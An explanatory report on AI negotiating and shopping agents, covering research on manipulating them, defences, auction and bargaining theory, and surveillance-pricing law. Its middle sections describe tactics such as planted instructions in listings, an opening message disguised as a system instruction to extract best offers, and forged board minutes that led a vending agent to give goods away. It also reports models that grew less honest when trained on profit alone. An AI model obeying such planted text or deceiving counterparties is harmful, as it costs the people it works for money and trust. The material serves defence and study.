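4. **What would I believe if the other side accepted?** Before it bids, the agent should list the kinds of seller that would say yes at that price and work out what the goods are worth on average from those sellers alone. It should bid only if that average is above the price. A bid of 65 for the server fails this test and a bid of 75 passes. For the company, every bid fails until someone has looked at the books.

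## Handling messages meant to change the agent's beliefs

When an agent asks why a server is for sale, the seller usually answers, and chooses the answer for its effect on the price. Suppose a seller asks 90 and attaches an inspection report. The buyer's limit was 80, so it would have refused without the report. If the report is genuine, the buyer gets a sound server worth 100 and gains 10. If the seller forged it to sell a faulty server worth 20, the buyer loses 70. A forged report may be identical to a genuine one, so a buyer that trusts such reports profits on average only if more than seven in eight are genuine.

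Whether a message is manipulative depends on how much surplus the agent ends up with, measured by the true facts, compared with what it would have had if it had ignored the message. The wording is a poor guide, because a courteous remark about procedure can do more harm by this standard than an obvious attempt to hijack the agent.

### An opponent that keeps whatever pays

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) built a counterparty on this principle by giving GPT-5.2 a set of written instructions and using a search program to improve them. In each of five rounds, the program wrote three variations of each surviving set, tested each version in several games against a fixed target model, and kept the four that earned the most. The counterparty's profit was the program's only feedback. Nobody told it which tactics to try or labelled the conversations as honest or deceptive.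 A search of this size tries about 60 sets of instructions, which almost any seller could afford.

In the main game, two players had up to ten turns to agree on how to divide 100. Each had a cost of 30, so their surpluses from any deal added up to 40, and both got zero if they failed to agree. Before the search, the opponent earned 20 to 22 on average, close to an even split. The table shows the results after the search, from 20 games per target. The last column is from a later test in which the targets had extra rules in their instructions.

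| Target | Opponent's surplus | Target's surplus | Target's surplus with extra rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 of the 100 in every game, although its cost was 30. GPT-5.2 looks safer only because it refused more often, which kept its opponent's average below 40. Its figures are consistent with making 13 deals in 20 games and losing about 20 on each. All six models would have done better by refusing every offer.

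The other three games had similar results. In one, the target sold something that cost it 40 to an opponent that valued it at 80, as in the server example. GPT-OSS-120B sold for about 20 on average. In another, the players could fund a shared project that cost 100 and was worth 70 to each of them. GPT-OSS-120B paid for all of it and lost 30. In the last, a sealed-bid auction for an item worth 30 to both players, the opponent's average gain rose from between 4 and 15 to between 17 and 29, depending on the target, and gaining 29 required winning with a bid of about 1.

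### What the opponent said

Wang and colleagues grouped the opponent's messages by similarity and had a language model label the groups. Many messages misstated the rules, such as how the game calculated surplus or which bids it allowed, and one claimed that the screen had swapped the two players' shares. Others claimed to come from an auditor or a test supervisor, threatened penalties for haggling, or invented a deadline. The opponent also used ordinary bargaining tactics, such as a low opening offer or an appeal to fairness.

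Wang and colleagues write that the opponent did not depend mainly on prompt injection, in which a counterparty plants instructions that look like orders from the agent's own operator. However, several of the example messages do tell the target to ignore its earlier instructions, and the paper does not measure how much each tactic earned. The tactics are also hard to separate, because a false notice that the rules reward quick acceptance contains no order but can have the same effect as one.

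Economic models of persuasion usually assume that a message can change only what the listener believes. A language model receives its principal's instructions and the counterparty's messages in one text, so a message can also change what the agent is trying to achieve. An agent that accepts 5 of 100 after reading that the game rewards agreement may have calculated its surplus correctly and then stopped pursuing it, in which case more accurate beliefs would not help.

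### Rules written from past losses

Wang and colleagues then improved the target models without retraining them. They gave each model the records of games in which it had been badly exploited, asked it to summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, and put the list at the top of its instructions. In the division game, GPT-5.2's average surplus rose from −13.1 to 9.3, and the other five models also moved from losses to gains.

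An even split would have given each target 20, and none recovered even half of that. The reported results also come from games against the opponent that had produced the records, with its instructions unchanged, whereas a real counterparty would run the search again. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that most of the improved targets held up against a new search and that a minority needed further rounds, but they give no figures.

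The six targets had only brief instructions and no outside checks. A single line of code that rejected any share below 30 would have prevented every loss in the division game, including losses to tactics that no search had found yet. The written rules got the targets more than zero, which this line cannot do.

### A planted request for the other side's best offer

In the MIT negotiation competition, people also found such tactics without a search program. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition, in which 278 participants in more than 40 countries wrote instructions for 451 agents. The agents held 180,098 negotiations over a rental contract, an employment contract, and the price of a table or chair.

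MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes one entrant's agent, Inject+Voss, which opened with what looked like a system instruction. The agent asked its counterpart to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promised to keep the answers hidden. If the counterpart later offered anything worse than what it had listed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept that. The agent claimed more value than any other, but its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4 percent for satisfaction. This lowered its overall ranking because the organisers counted satisfaction in the score. In a one-off sale, the counterpart's dissatisfaction would not have reduced the agent's gains.

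Vaccaro and colleagues also had GPT-4.5 score each agent's instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness in pressing its own interests). Across all negotiations, warm agents earned more and left their counterparts more satisfied, and dominant agents claimed more in price negotiations. When only completed deals are counted, dominant agents still earned more, but warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Warm agents earned more overall because fewer of their negotiations ended without a deal.

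These are correlations between agents that differed in many other ways, so they don't prove that adding warmth to an agent would help it. They do suggest deciding an agent's tone separately from its terms. An agent can thank the seller, ask questions and avoid insults while a program holds its price. A seller's charm shouldn't change the agent's terms either. One successful entry, Therapist 2.0, was told to build rapport above all else, then use everything it learned by listening to get as much as possible from the deal.

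### Honesty, credulity and training

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) measured how truthful and how trusting models are when they negotiate. Copies of the same model bargained over cheap groceries and household goods. The buyer and the seller simultaneously sent a price and a message in each round, for up to six rounds. Once the buyer's price reached the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two. Sometimes both knew the other's limit, sometimes only one did, and sometimes neither did. An agent that didn't know the other's limit knew only the range it lay in.

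GPT-5.2 rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against the speaker's own interest), and credulity from 0 (ignores what the other side says) to 4 (fully trusting). When only one side was informed, the five models tested scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty as the informed party, where 1 means misleading but technically true. As the uninformed party, they scored between 2.3 and 2.7 for credulity, which is slightly trusting. A second judge, GLM 5.2, ranked the conditions similarly but used a different threshold between misleading and lying.

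The misleading statements did not help the side that made them. Uninformed buyers got 58 to 70 percent of the total surplus, and uninformed sellers got 62 to 68 percent. In about two thirds of the negotiations, the uninformed side opened with a price that the other side could not have accepted. It then conceded more than agents did when both limits were known, but it still got the larger share. The informed side opened slightly less aggressively than when both limits were known, and it also conceded more. Similarly, Cosentino and colleagues found that in car negotiations, sellers who knew the buyer's priorities tended to accommodate them.

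Miceli-Barone and colleagues made a small model, Qwen3-8B, better at bargaining by training it with its own share of the surplus as the only reward. Training it as a buyer moved the price in its favour by 45 percent of the total surplus, and training it as a seller moved the price by 35 or 47 percent, depending on the training method. With the method that gave 47 percent, the average price was above the untrained buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average. Honesty fell by up to 0.72 points, although deception was not part of the reward.

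To find out how much the messages mattered, the researchers repeated some negotiations with the two sides exchanging only prices. The trained buyer's advantage almost vanished. The trained seller still got high prices when it made a deal, but in one condition the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 63 to 2.5 percent. Its messages had apparently persuaded buyers to accept prices they otherwise refused. An agent that reads only the price field is much harder to exploit in this way, but it cannot discuss delivery dates or learn that a server has a fault.

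### Sellers that only have to answer first

A seller can also mislead an agent through its listing, before any conversation begins. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market where customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid one of the businesses. Some businesses' descriptions contained one of five kinds of manipulation: invented awards, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, an instruction telling the agent to choose that business, or a stronger instruction disguised as an emergency alert.

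Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, but Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the emergency alert. Planted instructions often led GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to send every payment to the manipulating business. False claims of awards and popularity also worked on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

All the models also favored the first proposal they received, a weakness that a seller could exploit without saying anything false. They accepted the first proposal 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never took the third. Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted manipulation, chose the first every time in some tests. A business therefore gained more from replying quickly than from making a better offer. Agents also did worse with more choice. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total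 surplus fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the longer list led agents to contact unsuitable businesses and then accept their early proposals.

Some newer models still have such problems. *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports on nine models that went Christmas shopping 6,156 times. Every model except Claude Opus bought the fake deal at least once. A principal therefore cannot assume that a recent model is a careful shopper, and needs defences that work even when the seller has persuaded the model.

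### Price limits and payoff checks in code

The most dependable defence is a program that calculates the principal's surplus from every proposed deal and blocks any deal whose surplus is below a set minimum. It should take the value from the principal and the price from the contract itself, including fees, quantities, currency and renewal terms. Even if a seller persuades the model that the screen has swapped the two shares, the program still uses the actual figures. It would have stopped the losing deals in Wang and colleagues' division, trading and project games, and the purchases above the limit in the experiment with the trained seller.

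A payoff check has three weaknesses. A deal just inside the limit passes, so the optimised opponent could still have taken nearly all 40 in the division game. The check also doesn't protect an agent that a seller has talked out of a good deal. The targets in the auction bid almost nothing, and their bids pass the check because a losing bid costs nothing. In that auction, the principal can have code calculate the bid, or require the model to stay within a range around a bid prepared in advance. Finally, the check depends on an accurate limit. If a seller's message can raise the buyer's limit from 80 to 92, the program will enforce 92. The principal should therefore fix the limit before the agent reads any messages, and allow changes only after a check of the new evidence.

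The same program can counter the bias towards early proposals by holding back all quotes until a set number have arrived or a set time has passed, then showing them to the model together in random order. A seller with several accounts could still submit all the quotes, so the program should count only quotes from sellers it can tell are distinct.

### Rules from a trusted source

Before negotiating, the agent should load the marketplace's rules from the marketplace itself, including the units, deadlines, fees and how a deal becomes binding. If a message contradicts the stored rules, the agent should follow the stored rules. It should follow instructions from its principal only if they arrive through a channel that the counterparty cannot write to.

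In late 2025, an AI agent ran a vending machine for three weeks as a staged shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. According to the Journal's account, which To Vima republished, a journalist invented a company rule, told the agent it was breaking that rule, and said it had to stop charging. The agent set every price to zero. After an upgrade, another journalist produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the powers of the agent's AI supervisor. The supervisor eventually accepted them, and everything was free again. A sign-in that only the owner could use would have made both claims irrelevant.

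An agent that dismisses every outside claim about rules will also miss true ones. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a similar shop in the company's own offices, the agents were about to agree on a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later. A staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and the agents cancelled the deal. An agent should check a claim like this with a trusted source before it acts.

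Even when the rules are stored separately, the model still reads the seller's text and reacts to it. In a stricter design, a separate program, or a second model with no authority to act, turns each message into a form with fields for price, quantity, delivery date and claims about the goods. The negotiating model receives only the form, so most planted instructions never reach it. A skilled attacker might still mislead the second model, and false claims about the goods can still reach the negotiating model through the form.

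### Checking a claim before it moves a credence

How far a claim should move the agent's credence depends on how often sellers would make it if it were false. Suppose that every seller of a sound server says that it passed inspection, and that a seller of a faulty one says so with probability m. If the buyer's credence was q, Bayes' rule gives the new credence

q′ = q / (q + (1 − q) × m).

With q at 0.75 and the buyer's limit at 20 + 80q, as before, this gives the following results.

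| How often sellers of faulty servers make the claim | New credence | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.75 | 80 |
| Half the time | 0.86 | 88.6 |
| One time in ten | 0.97 | 97.4 |
| Never | 1 | 100 |

A sentence in a chat takes almost no effort to write, so m is close to 1 and the agent should not change its limit. A certificate that the agent can confirm with an independent laboratory belongs in the lower rows. The agent can estimate m from its own purchases by recording which claims came with goods that proved faulty. It must keep updating the estimate, because sellers will repeat whatever messages work.

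Sellers can discourage checking by claiming that time is short. Suppose the server costs 70. If the buyer buys it immediately, it gains 80 − 70 = 10 on average. If it has the server inspected first and buys it only if it is sound, it gains 0.75 × 30 = 22.5 on average, provided the offer still stands and the inspection is free. Waiting is better unless the chance of losing the offer is above 56 percent. The agent should use its own estimate of that chance, which a countdown on the seller's page should hardly affect.

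Some claims should not change the limit. A seller's costs, hardships and other customers do not affect what the server is worth to the buyer, but they may affect which prices the seller will accept, so the agent can use claims about them to plan its offers.

Checking facts does little against a seller that misleads without lying. In one of Miceli-Barone and colleagues' negotiations, a seller that could have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price, and no source could prove that false. A true but one-sided description is even harder to catch, because every sentence passes a fact check and the harm lies in what the seller left out. The agent should keep its own list of facts it needs before buying and ask for any that are missing. If the seller will not provide them, the agent can ask for a refund clause instead.

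### Separating negotiation from the authority to pay

The model that talks to the seller should not be able to spend money. It can send a proposed contract to a separate process that has not seen the conversation and checks the contract against the principal's request. Anthropic gave its shopkeeper no access to a payment system, so a person had to approve its purchases. The company also found that forcing the agent to research prices and delivery times before quoting was among its most useful changes.

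A second model is a weak substitute for an independent check if it receives the same arguments as the first. In Anthropic's shop, an AI supervisor based on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. After the supervisor was added, discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The controls on payment therefore have to cover everything that transfers value, including refunds, credits, free extras and cancelled fees.

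Even a fully independent payment process protects only money, and Inject+Voss took information. The damage came later, through deals that looked normal, which is another reason to keep the principal's true limit out of the negotiating model. Small purchases can also each be approved and still add up to a large loss, so the process needs a limit on total spending as well as on each payment.

### Asking the principal

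The remaining cases should go to a person. Bansal and colleagues recommend that people keep control of high-stakes transactions. Some messages deserve a person's attention even when the sum is small, including a claim that the rules have changed, a request for secrecy, an order that seems to come from the principal through an unusual channel, and any argument for raising the limit.

The agent can weigh the interruption against the risk. If a bad server would cost the principal 45 and each question takes up time worth 5, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a bad deal is above one in nine, assuming the principal would spot it. The principal won't always spot it, because a forged report may fool a person as easily as a model, and an agent that a seller has persuaded will repeat the seller's case in its own words. The program should therefore write the request, listing the contract terms,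 the failed check and any unconfirmed claims.

A busy principal who gets frequent questions may also start approving requests without reading them. A counterparty could cause this by sending many odd but harmless requests before the one that matters. The program can limit how many questions each seller may trigger and drop any seller that exceeds the limit. If the principal does not answer before an offer expires, the agent should let the offer go.

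## Choosing the rules under which agents trade

The defences so far are all for cases where a seller can use what it learns about the agent to get a higher price. Some trading rules prevent this or greatly limit it. A principal that can choose where its agent trades should consider those rules before working on the agent's tactics.

Economists call a set of trading rules a mechanism. It specifies which messages each party may send, and who gets the goods and who pays what after each combination of messages. A mechanism is incentive compatible if no party can gain by misstating its private information. The strongest version requires this to hold whatever the other parties do, while a weaker version requires it to hold only on average and only if the others are truthful.

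### Bidding the true value

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a server is worth 80 to the agent. The table shows what the agent gains from three possible bids.

| Highest rival bid | Agent bids 60 | Agent bids 80 | Agent bids 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 70 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Bidding 80 is never worse than any other bid, because the agent's bid determines only whether it wins, and a rival's bid sets the price. The agent doesn't need to estimate its rivals' values or hide its own from them. A rival with a perfect model of the agent still cannot get the server for less.

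A seller that knows the agent's limit can still raise the price the agent pays. It can usually set a reserve price, below which it will not sell, and this works like one more rival bid. Suppose the highest rival bid is 50, and the seller has inferred from the agent's shopping that its limit is 80. If the seller sets a reserve of 79, bidding 80 is still the agent's best choice, but the agent pays 79 instead of 50 and gains 1 instead of 30. A seller that can see the bids can get the same result by inventing a rival bid of 79.

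A reserve based on the agent's past bids also removes the reason to be truthful. Suppose the agent enters ten such auctions, and the seller sets each reserve 1 below the agent's previous bid. If the agent bids its true value of 80 every time, it gains 30 in the first auction and 1 in each of the others, or 39 in total. If it bids 55 every time, it gains 30 and then 26 in each of the others, or 264 in total. But a bid of 55 loses whenever a rival bids between 55 and 80, so the agent again has to guess what its rivals will bid.

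A seller can learn from bids without this side effect if it bases each bidder's reserve only on other bidders' records. Even then, one of those other bidders may be another agent working for the same principal. Before an agent bids its true value, it should find out what data the reserve depends on and whether the seller must set the reserve before seeing the bids.

### Why no rule completes every good deal

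With one buyer and one seller, no rival bid sets the price. A marketplace could imitate the auction by having the buyer pay the seller's stated cost and giving the seller the buyer's stated value. Neither side's statement would affect its own price, so both could safely tell the truth. But if the value is 80 and the cost is 30, the buyer pays 30, the seller receives 80, and somebody else has to contribute the other 50. When values and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, this contribution averages 16.7 per pair, equal to the entire gain from trade.

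Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no cleverer rule solves this problem. They assumed that each side knows only its own number, that the two numbers are independent, and that the ranges of possible values and costs overlap. No mechanism can then meet all four of these conditions:

- the two sides trade whenever the value exceeds the cost;
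- each side does best on average by being truthful;
- neither side expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider pays a subsidy.

The theorem rules out a marketplace that completes every worthwhile deal by asking two agents for their limits and dividing the gain. It doesn't apply when a gain is certain. If every buyer values the item at 60 or more and every seller's cost is 40 or less, both sides will always accept a fixed price of 50. The theorem also assumes that neither side can prove its limit.

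### Sealed offers

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple alternative in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), in which the buyer and seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices.

Suppose the value v and the cost c are each spread evenly from 0 to 1. Both sides then have a reason to exaggerate, because each one's offer affects the price. In the best-known equilibrium,

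buyer's offer = 2v/3 + 1/12

seller's offer = 2c/3 + 1/4.

The buyer's offer reaches the seller's only when v − c ≥ 1/4, so deals with smaller gains fail. To find how much this loses, let d be the gap v − c. Gaps of size d occur with density 1 − d, so the average gain per pair is

possible: ∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 1/6

realised: ∫ from 1/4 to 1 of d(1 − d) dd = 9/64.

The second figure is 27/32 of the first, or about 84 percent. Only 9/16 of the worthwhile deals go through, but the ones that fail are the least valuable. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no mechanism can realise more of the gains in this case without a subsidy. The game also has other equilibria, some much worse, so two agents that follow different conventions may do worse.

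On a scale of 0 to 100, a buyer with a value of 80 offers 61.7, and a seller with a cost of 40 asks 51.7. They trade at 56.7. If the seller's cost is 60, it asks 65 and the deal fails, even though a trade would have created a gain of 20. If the buyer offered its full 80, it would save this deal but pay more in the others, and its average gain would fall from 15.1 under the formula to 11.3.

Sealed offers also make a good model of the agent less valuable to its counterparty. If the seller with a cost of 40 knows that this buyer will offer 61.7, it can ask exactly that, which raises the price by 5. If the same seller could make a final offer instead, it would ask 79.

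### What each kind of market protects

The table compares four arrangements for one buyer and one seller, with the value and cost again spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| Arrangement | Pairs that trade | Buyer's average surplus | Seller's average surplus | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller knows the buyer's value and makes a final offer | 50% | 0 | 16.7 | 100% |
| Seller makes a final offer without knowing it | 25% | 4.2 | 8.3 | 75% |
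| A third party posts a price of 50 | 25% | 6.3 | 6.3 | 75% |
| Sealed offers | 28% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 84% |

An agent shouldn't judge a marketplace by how many deals close there, because the arrangement that completes every good deal leaves the buyer with no gain from trading.

**Posted prices** give the best protection against a seller's estimate of the agent's limit, if everyone actually pays the same price. The agent reveals only whether its limit is above the price. A seller can still use its estimate to choose which products to show the agent.

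**A broker** learns both sides' limits and hides each from the other. It can give both sides a reason to be truthful by doing the sealed-offer arithmetic for them. It completes a deal only if the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c by at least 25, and it sets the price at (v + c)/3 + 16.7. The broker must let smaller deals fail. If it told a buyer and seller that they had missed a gain of 20, they would trade without it, and next time they would misstate their limits to the broker. A broker that earns a commission on each sale will be tempted to tell them. The broker also holds a list of private limits that sellers would pay to see.

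Sealed offers stop a seller from adjusting its price to the agent's concessions, since the agent makes only one offer. But anyone who knows the formula can still calculate the agent's limit from that offer, for example a limit of 80 from an offer of 61.7. The marketplace should therefore destroy losing offers, or at least keep them from sellers the agent may meet again.

### Computing only whether a deal exists

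Cryptography can do part of a broker's work without anyone learning both limits. In Roy and Singh's system, the two agents first check whether a deal is possible. Each encrypts its limit, and they jointly calculate whether the buyer's highest price is at least the seller's lowest. Both agents learn only "yes" or "no". The check added 120 milliseconds on a fast device, and Roy and Singh report that it raised the success rate by 8 percent because agents stopped pursuing hopeless negotiations.

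A seller that enters its real cost learns nothing from a "yes" that should change its price, since it already knew that only buyers with higher limits could buy. But the calculation doesn't force the seller to enter its real cost. It could enter 70, then 55 after a "no", and so on. Seven checks are enough to locate a limit between 0 and 100 to within 1. The buyer's agent would have answered a series of screening offers without any chance of a sale.

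The marketplace should therefore allow only one check per item for each pair of principals, and require the seller to sell at the price it entered if the buyer accepts. A more complete solution is to run the whole sealed-offer game under encryption and release a price only if the two sides trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would still apply, because it depends on what the parties have reason to say, which encryption doesn't change.

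Each agent also needs to know that the other is running the agreed program. Roy and Singh propose secure hardware that reports a fingerprint of the running code, which the other agent compares with a public registry. This proves which program is running, but not whether the numbers fed into it are true.

### Disclosing a limit on conditions

If an agent could prove its limit, the theorem would no longer apply, but a buyer that simply proves it will pay at most 80 invites the seller to ask for 79. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study agents that can make disclosure of their private information conditional. Each party submits a program that reads the other's program before deciding whether to disclose and what to do.

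Suppose the server is worth 80 to the buyer and costs the seller 60. With sealed offers, this deal fails. Here, the buyer's program proves the buyer's limit only if the seller's program is bound to prove the seller's cost and trade halfway between the two. The seller's program has the matching condition, so they trade at 70 and each side gains 10. If either side submits a program that would use the information differently, the other side's program reveals nothing and doesn't trade.

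DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate the need for conditions on disclosure with two countries close to war. One has a stronger army than its rival believes, and could prevent the war by letting inspectors in. But the inspectors would also find its weak point, which the rival could then attack, so the first country keeps them out and the war follows. With conditional disclosure, it can admit them if the rival is already bound not to exploit the weak point.

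Such programs can provably achieve any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each party at least what it could expect if the others tried to punish it. Truthfulness no longer has to be in each party's interest, because the model assumes that a party can withhold a fact but cannot fake one.

There is a technical obstacle, since each program's choice depends on the other's. If each simulates the other, the simulations could go on forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs end the chain by cooperating without checking with a small probability ε, using a shared random signal so that they do so together. This leaves a small opening for a cheat, whose gain is at most

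(largest possible payoff) × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1).

With ε at 1 percent, that is about 2 percent of the largest payoff.

The other assumptions are hard to meet. Each side has to verify that the program it reads is the one that will run, without learning the other side's private limit from the code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed environment that erases itself if a copy tries to send out anything undisclosed. The two sides must also agree on a division, and a buyer and seller may disagree about whether halfway is fair. DiGiovanni and Clifton present the scheme as an ideal and say that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough for it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that revealing source code may be impractical.

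For purchases, the hardest assumption to satisfy is that a party can prove its limit. A bank can confirm that an agent's account holds 80, and a principal can sign a statement authorising the agent to spend 80. Neither proves what the server is worth to the principal, who could just as easily sign one for 60.

### Proving the signal or the pricing rule

Sellers can more realistically prove narrower facts about how they reached a price. Xie distinguishes between proving the signal, which is the information the seller's agent received about the buyer's value, and proving the rule, which means showing that the price came from the formula the seller had promised to use. A seller can prove one and still face a dispute about the other.

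Suppose an item is worth either 100 or 300 to the buyer, with equal probability. The seller's signal is right 78 percent of the time and the buyer's 72 percent, as in one of Xie's numerical examples, here multiplied by 100. Both agents again follow the rule that the buyer keeps a fifth of the item's estimated value. The seller's signal is high and the buyer's is low.

The seller estimates the value at 256, so its rule gives a price of 205. The buyer estimates 156 from its own signal alone, so it will pay at most 125. If the seller proves that its signal was high, the buyer's estimate rises to 216 and its ceiling to 173. The seller would need a separate proof to show that 205 came from the promised rule and not from a guess about how badly the buyer needs the item, and that proof wouldn't raise the buyer's estimate. Even with both proofs, the seller asks 205 and the buyer will pay only 173.

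Xie finds that sellers may supply too much proof of a high signal, because it can persuade a buyer to accept a higher price. They may supply too little proof of a restrained rule, because part of the benefit goes to buyers, who can skip their own checks.

Proof can also change the instructions that principals write. In one of Xie's examples, the buyer's principal demands a quarter of the item's value when the seller's pricing can't be verified, but only a twentieth when the seller can prove restraint. The seller then chooses restraint and earns 29 percent more, before the cost of the proof. Xie chose the numbers to show that this can happen, and the paper has no experiments measuring how often it would.

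An agent should request proof of whichever fact would change its decision. If it suspects that the seller used its principal's browsing history, it needs proof of which data the pricing program read. If it doubts that the goods are as described, it needs an inspection. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which Xie cites, keeps signed records of what a principal authorised. These records can show whether an agent was allowed to pay 205, but not whether paying that much was a good decision.

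### The law on personalised prices

If a seller won't accept such rules voluntarily, legislators may impose some. In 2026, several American governments restricted personalised pricing, which many consumer advocates call "surveillance pricing".

In a preliminary study published in January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, found that grocers, clothing companies and others were using outside firms to help tailor online prices, as Durbin (2026) reports in *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*. The data used for this included shoppers' locations, browsing histories and how long they left items in their carts. The commission still considers the extent of the practice poorly understood, and in October 2026 it ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to answer questions about it.

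New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, passed in 2025, requires only a notice. According to Skadden's *Maryland Becomes the First State to Restrict Surveillance Pricing* (2026), a retailer whose algorithm sets prices from consumers' personal data must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." A federal judge dismissed a free-speech challenge from the National Retail Federation in October 2025.

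Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey went further in 2026. Maryland's law, in force since October 1, bars certain food retailers and delivery services from using personal data to charge a particular consumer more, according to Venable's *Maryland Leads Wave of State Surveillance Pricing Regulation* (2026). A company that corrects a violation in time avoids enforcement, and BCLP's *Maryland Gets Crabby with Surveillance Pricing* notes that consumers cannot sue under the law. New Jersey's ban focuses on groceries. Connecticut's law covers retail sales of physical goods but exempts loyalty programmes and discounts for broad groups such as veterans, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Midyear Personalized Pricing Roundup* (2026). From July 2027 it also requires a blunter notice than New York's, quoted in InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026): "THIS PRICE WAS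 INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA."

Seattle banned surveillance pricing in October 2026, and on November 12 New York City's council voted 44 to 5 to ban it too. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that New York State's legislature passed a similar bill in June. By mid-November, the mayor had not signed the city's bill and the governor had not signed the state's. The city's ban would take effect a year after becoming law.

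At the national level, the FTC proposed in August 2026 to treat secret personalised pricing as a likely violation of existing law. In its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), the FTC concedes that Congress has not empowered it to ban the practice outright. Where consumers expect everyone to pay the same, a seller would have to disclose that a price is personalised, the basis for personalising it, and the types of data used. The FTC had not published a final version by mid-November. Congress could still override the states, as the White House urged it in March 2026 to do for burdensome state AI laws.

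Since May 2022, European Union law has required online sellers to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price, under a rule added by Directive 2019/2161. Sellers don't have to say which data they used or whether the price went up.

### Whether the law reaches prices that agents negotiate

Legislators wrote these laws for shops that show prices to people, so applying them to two negotiating programs takes some interpretation. New York City's bill has the broadest wording. According to *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026), it covers any price set even partly by an algorithm that uses personal data to offer customers different prices for the same goods. Personal data includes anything that could reasonably be linked to a specific consumer or device. The bill exempts certain disclosed discounts, insurance, credit reports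 and pricing that other laws authorise.

A seller's agent that looked up a consumer's purchase history and then asked for 79 would probably break this rule. It is less clear whether the agent would break it by using a limit it learned from the negotiation itself. Questions and counteroffers from the buyer's agent can also be linked to a particular customer, and the bill has no general exception for haggling. Read literally, the bill might stop a seller's program from giving one customer a lower price for bargaining harder. It seems less likely to cover a seller that offers everyone the same series of falling prices, although customers who accept at different points pay different amounts.

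The FTC's draft probably covers fewer negotiated prices, because it depends on what consumers expect, and people who send an agent to haggle expect prices to vary. It would still apply to a seller that misleads buyers about the reason for a price, such as by presenting an increase as a loyalty discount. The European notice requirement depends on how the seller set the price, so it would seem to apply to a seller's bot that personalises its offers to a consumer.

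Most of these rules protect consumers, so they offer little protection to an agent that buys for a company. Holland & Knight (2026) point to another American law that enforcers have revived, the Robinson-Patman Act, which restricts charging competing businesses different prices for the same goods.

The New York City bill would require businesses that use surveillance pricing or offer custom discounts to let shoppers ask which personal data affected a price, and how. A consumer's agent could ask every time, which few people would bother to do themselves.

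### The case for and against bans

George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Smalley, calls the practice "viscerally offensive" to consumers because it removes the advantage they had when sellers set prices without knowing who would buy. This advantage is the buyers' information rent. Advocates are especially worried about buyers with urgent needs. In one of the FTC's examples, a ride-hailing company charges more for a trip to a medical facility when it infers an emergency from its data.

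The Center for American Progress, in *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026), asks the FTC to go beyond disclosure and limit harmful uses of personal data. Under New York's disclosure wording, a shopper learns that a price is personalized but not whether it is higher or lower than what others pay. A person can do little with that information, though an agent could treat it as a reason to get quotes elsewhere.

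The Future of Privacy Forum, which also commented on the FTC's draft, says that many retailers personalise prices to offer discounts, for example to students and older people. Nicholas Buchholz and coauthors, whom the FTC cites, call the welfare effect of price discrimination "known to be ambiguous and thus a matter of empirical measurement". Most of ZipRecruiter's customers would have paid less under personalised prices than under the best single price, so New York City's mayor overstated the harm in telling reporters that when companies price from personal data, "you only stand to lose". But ZipRecruiter's customers as a group would have lost, which supports the advocates. The FTC also reads the research as showing that consumers become less likely to benefit as the methods grow more sophisticated.

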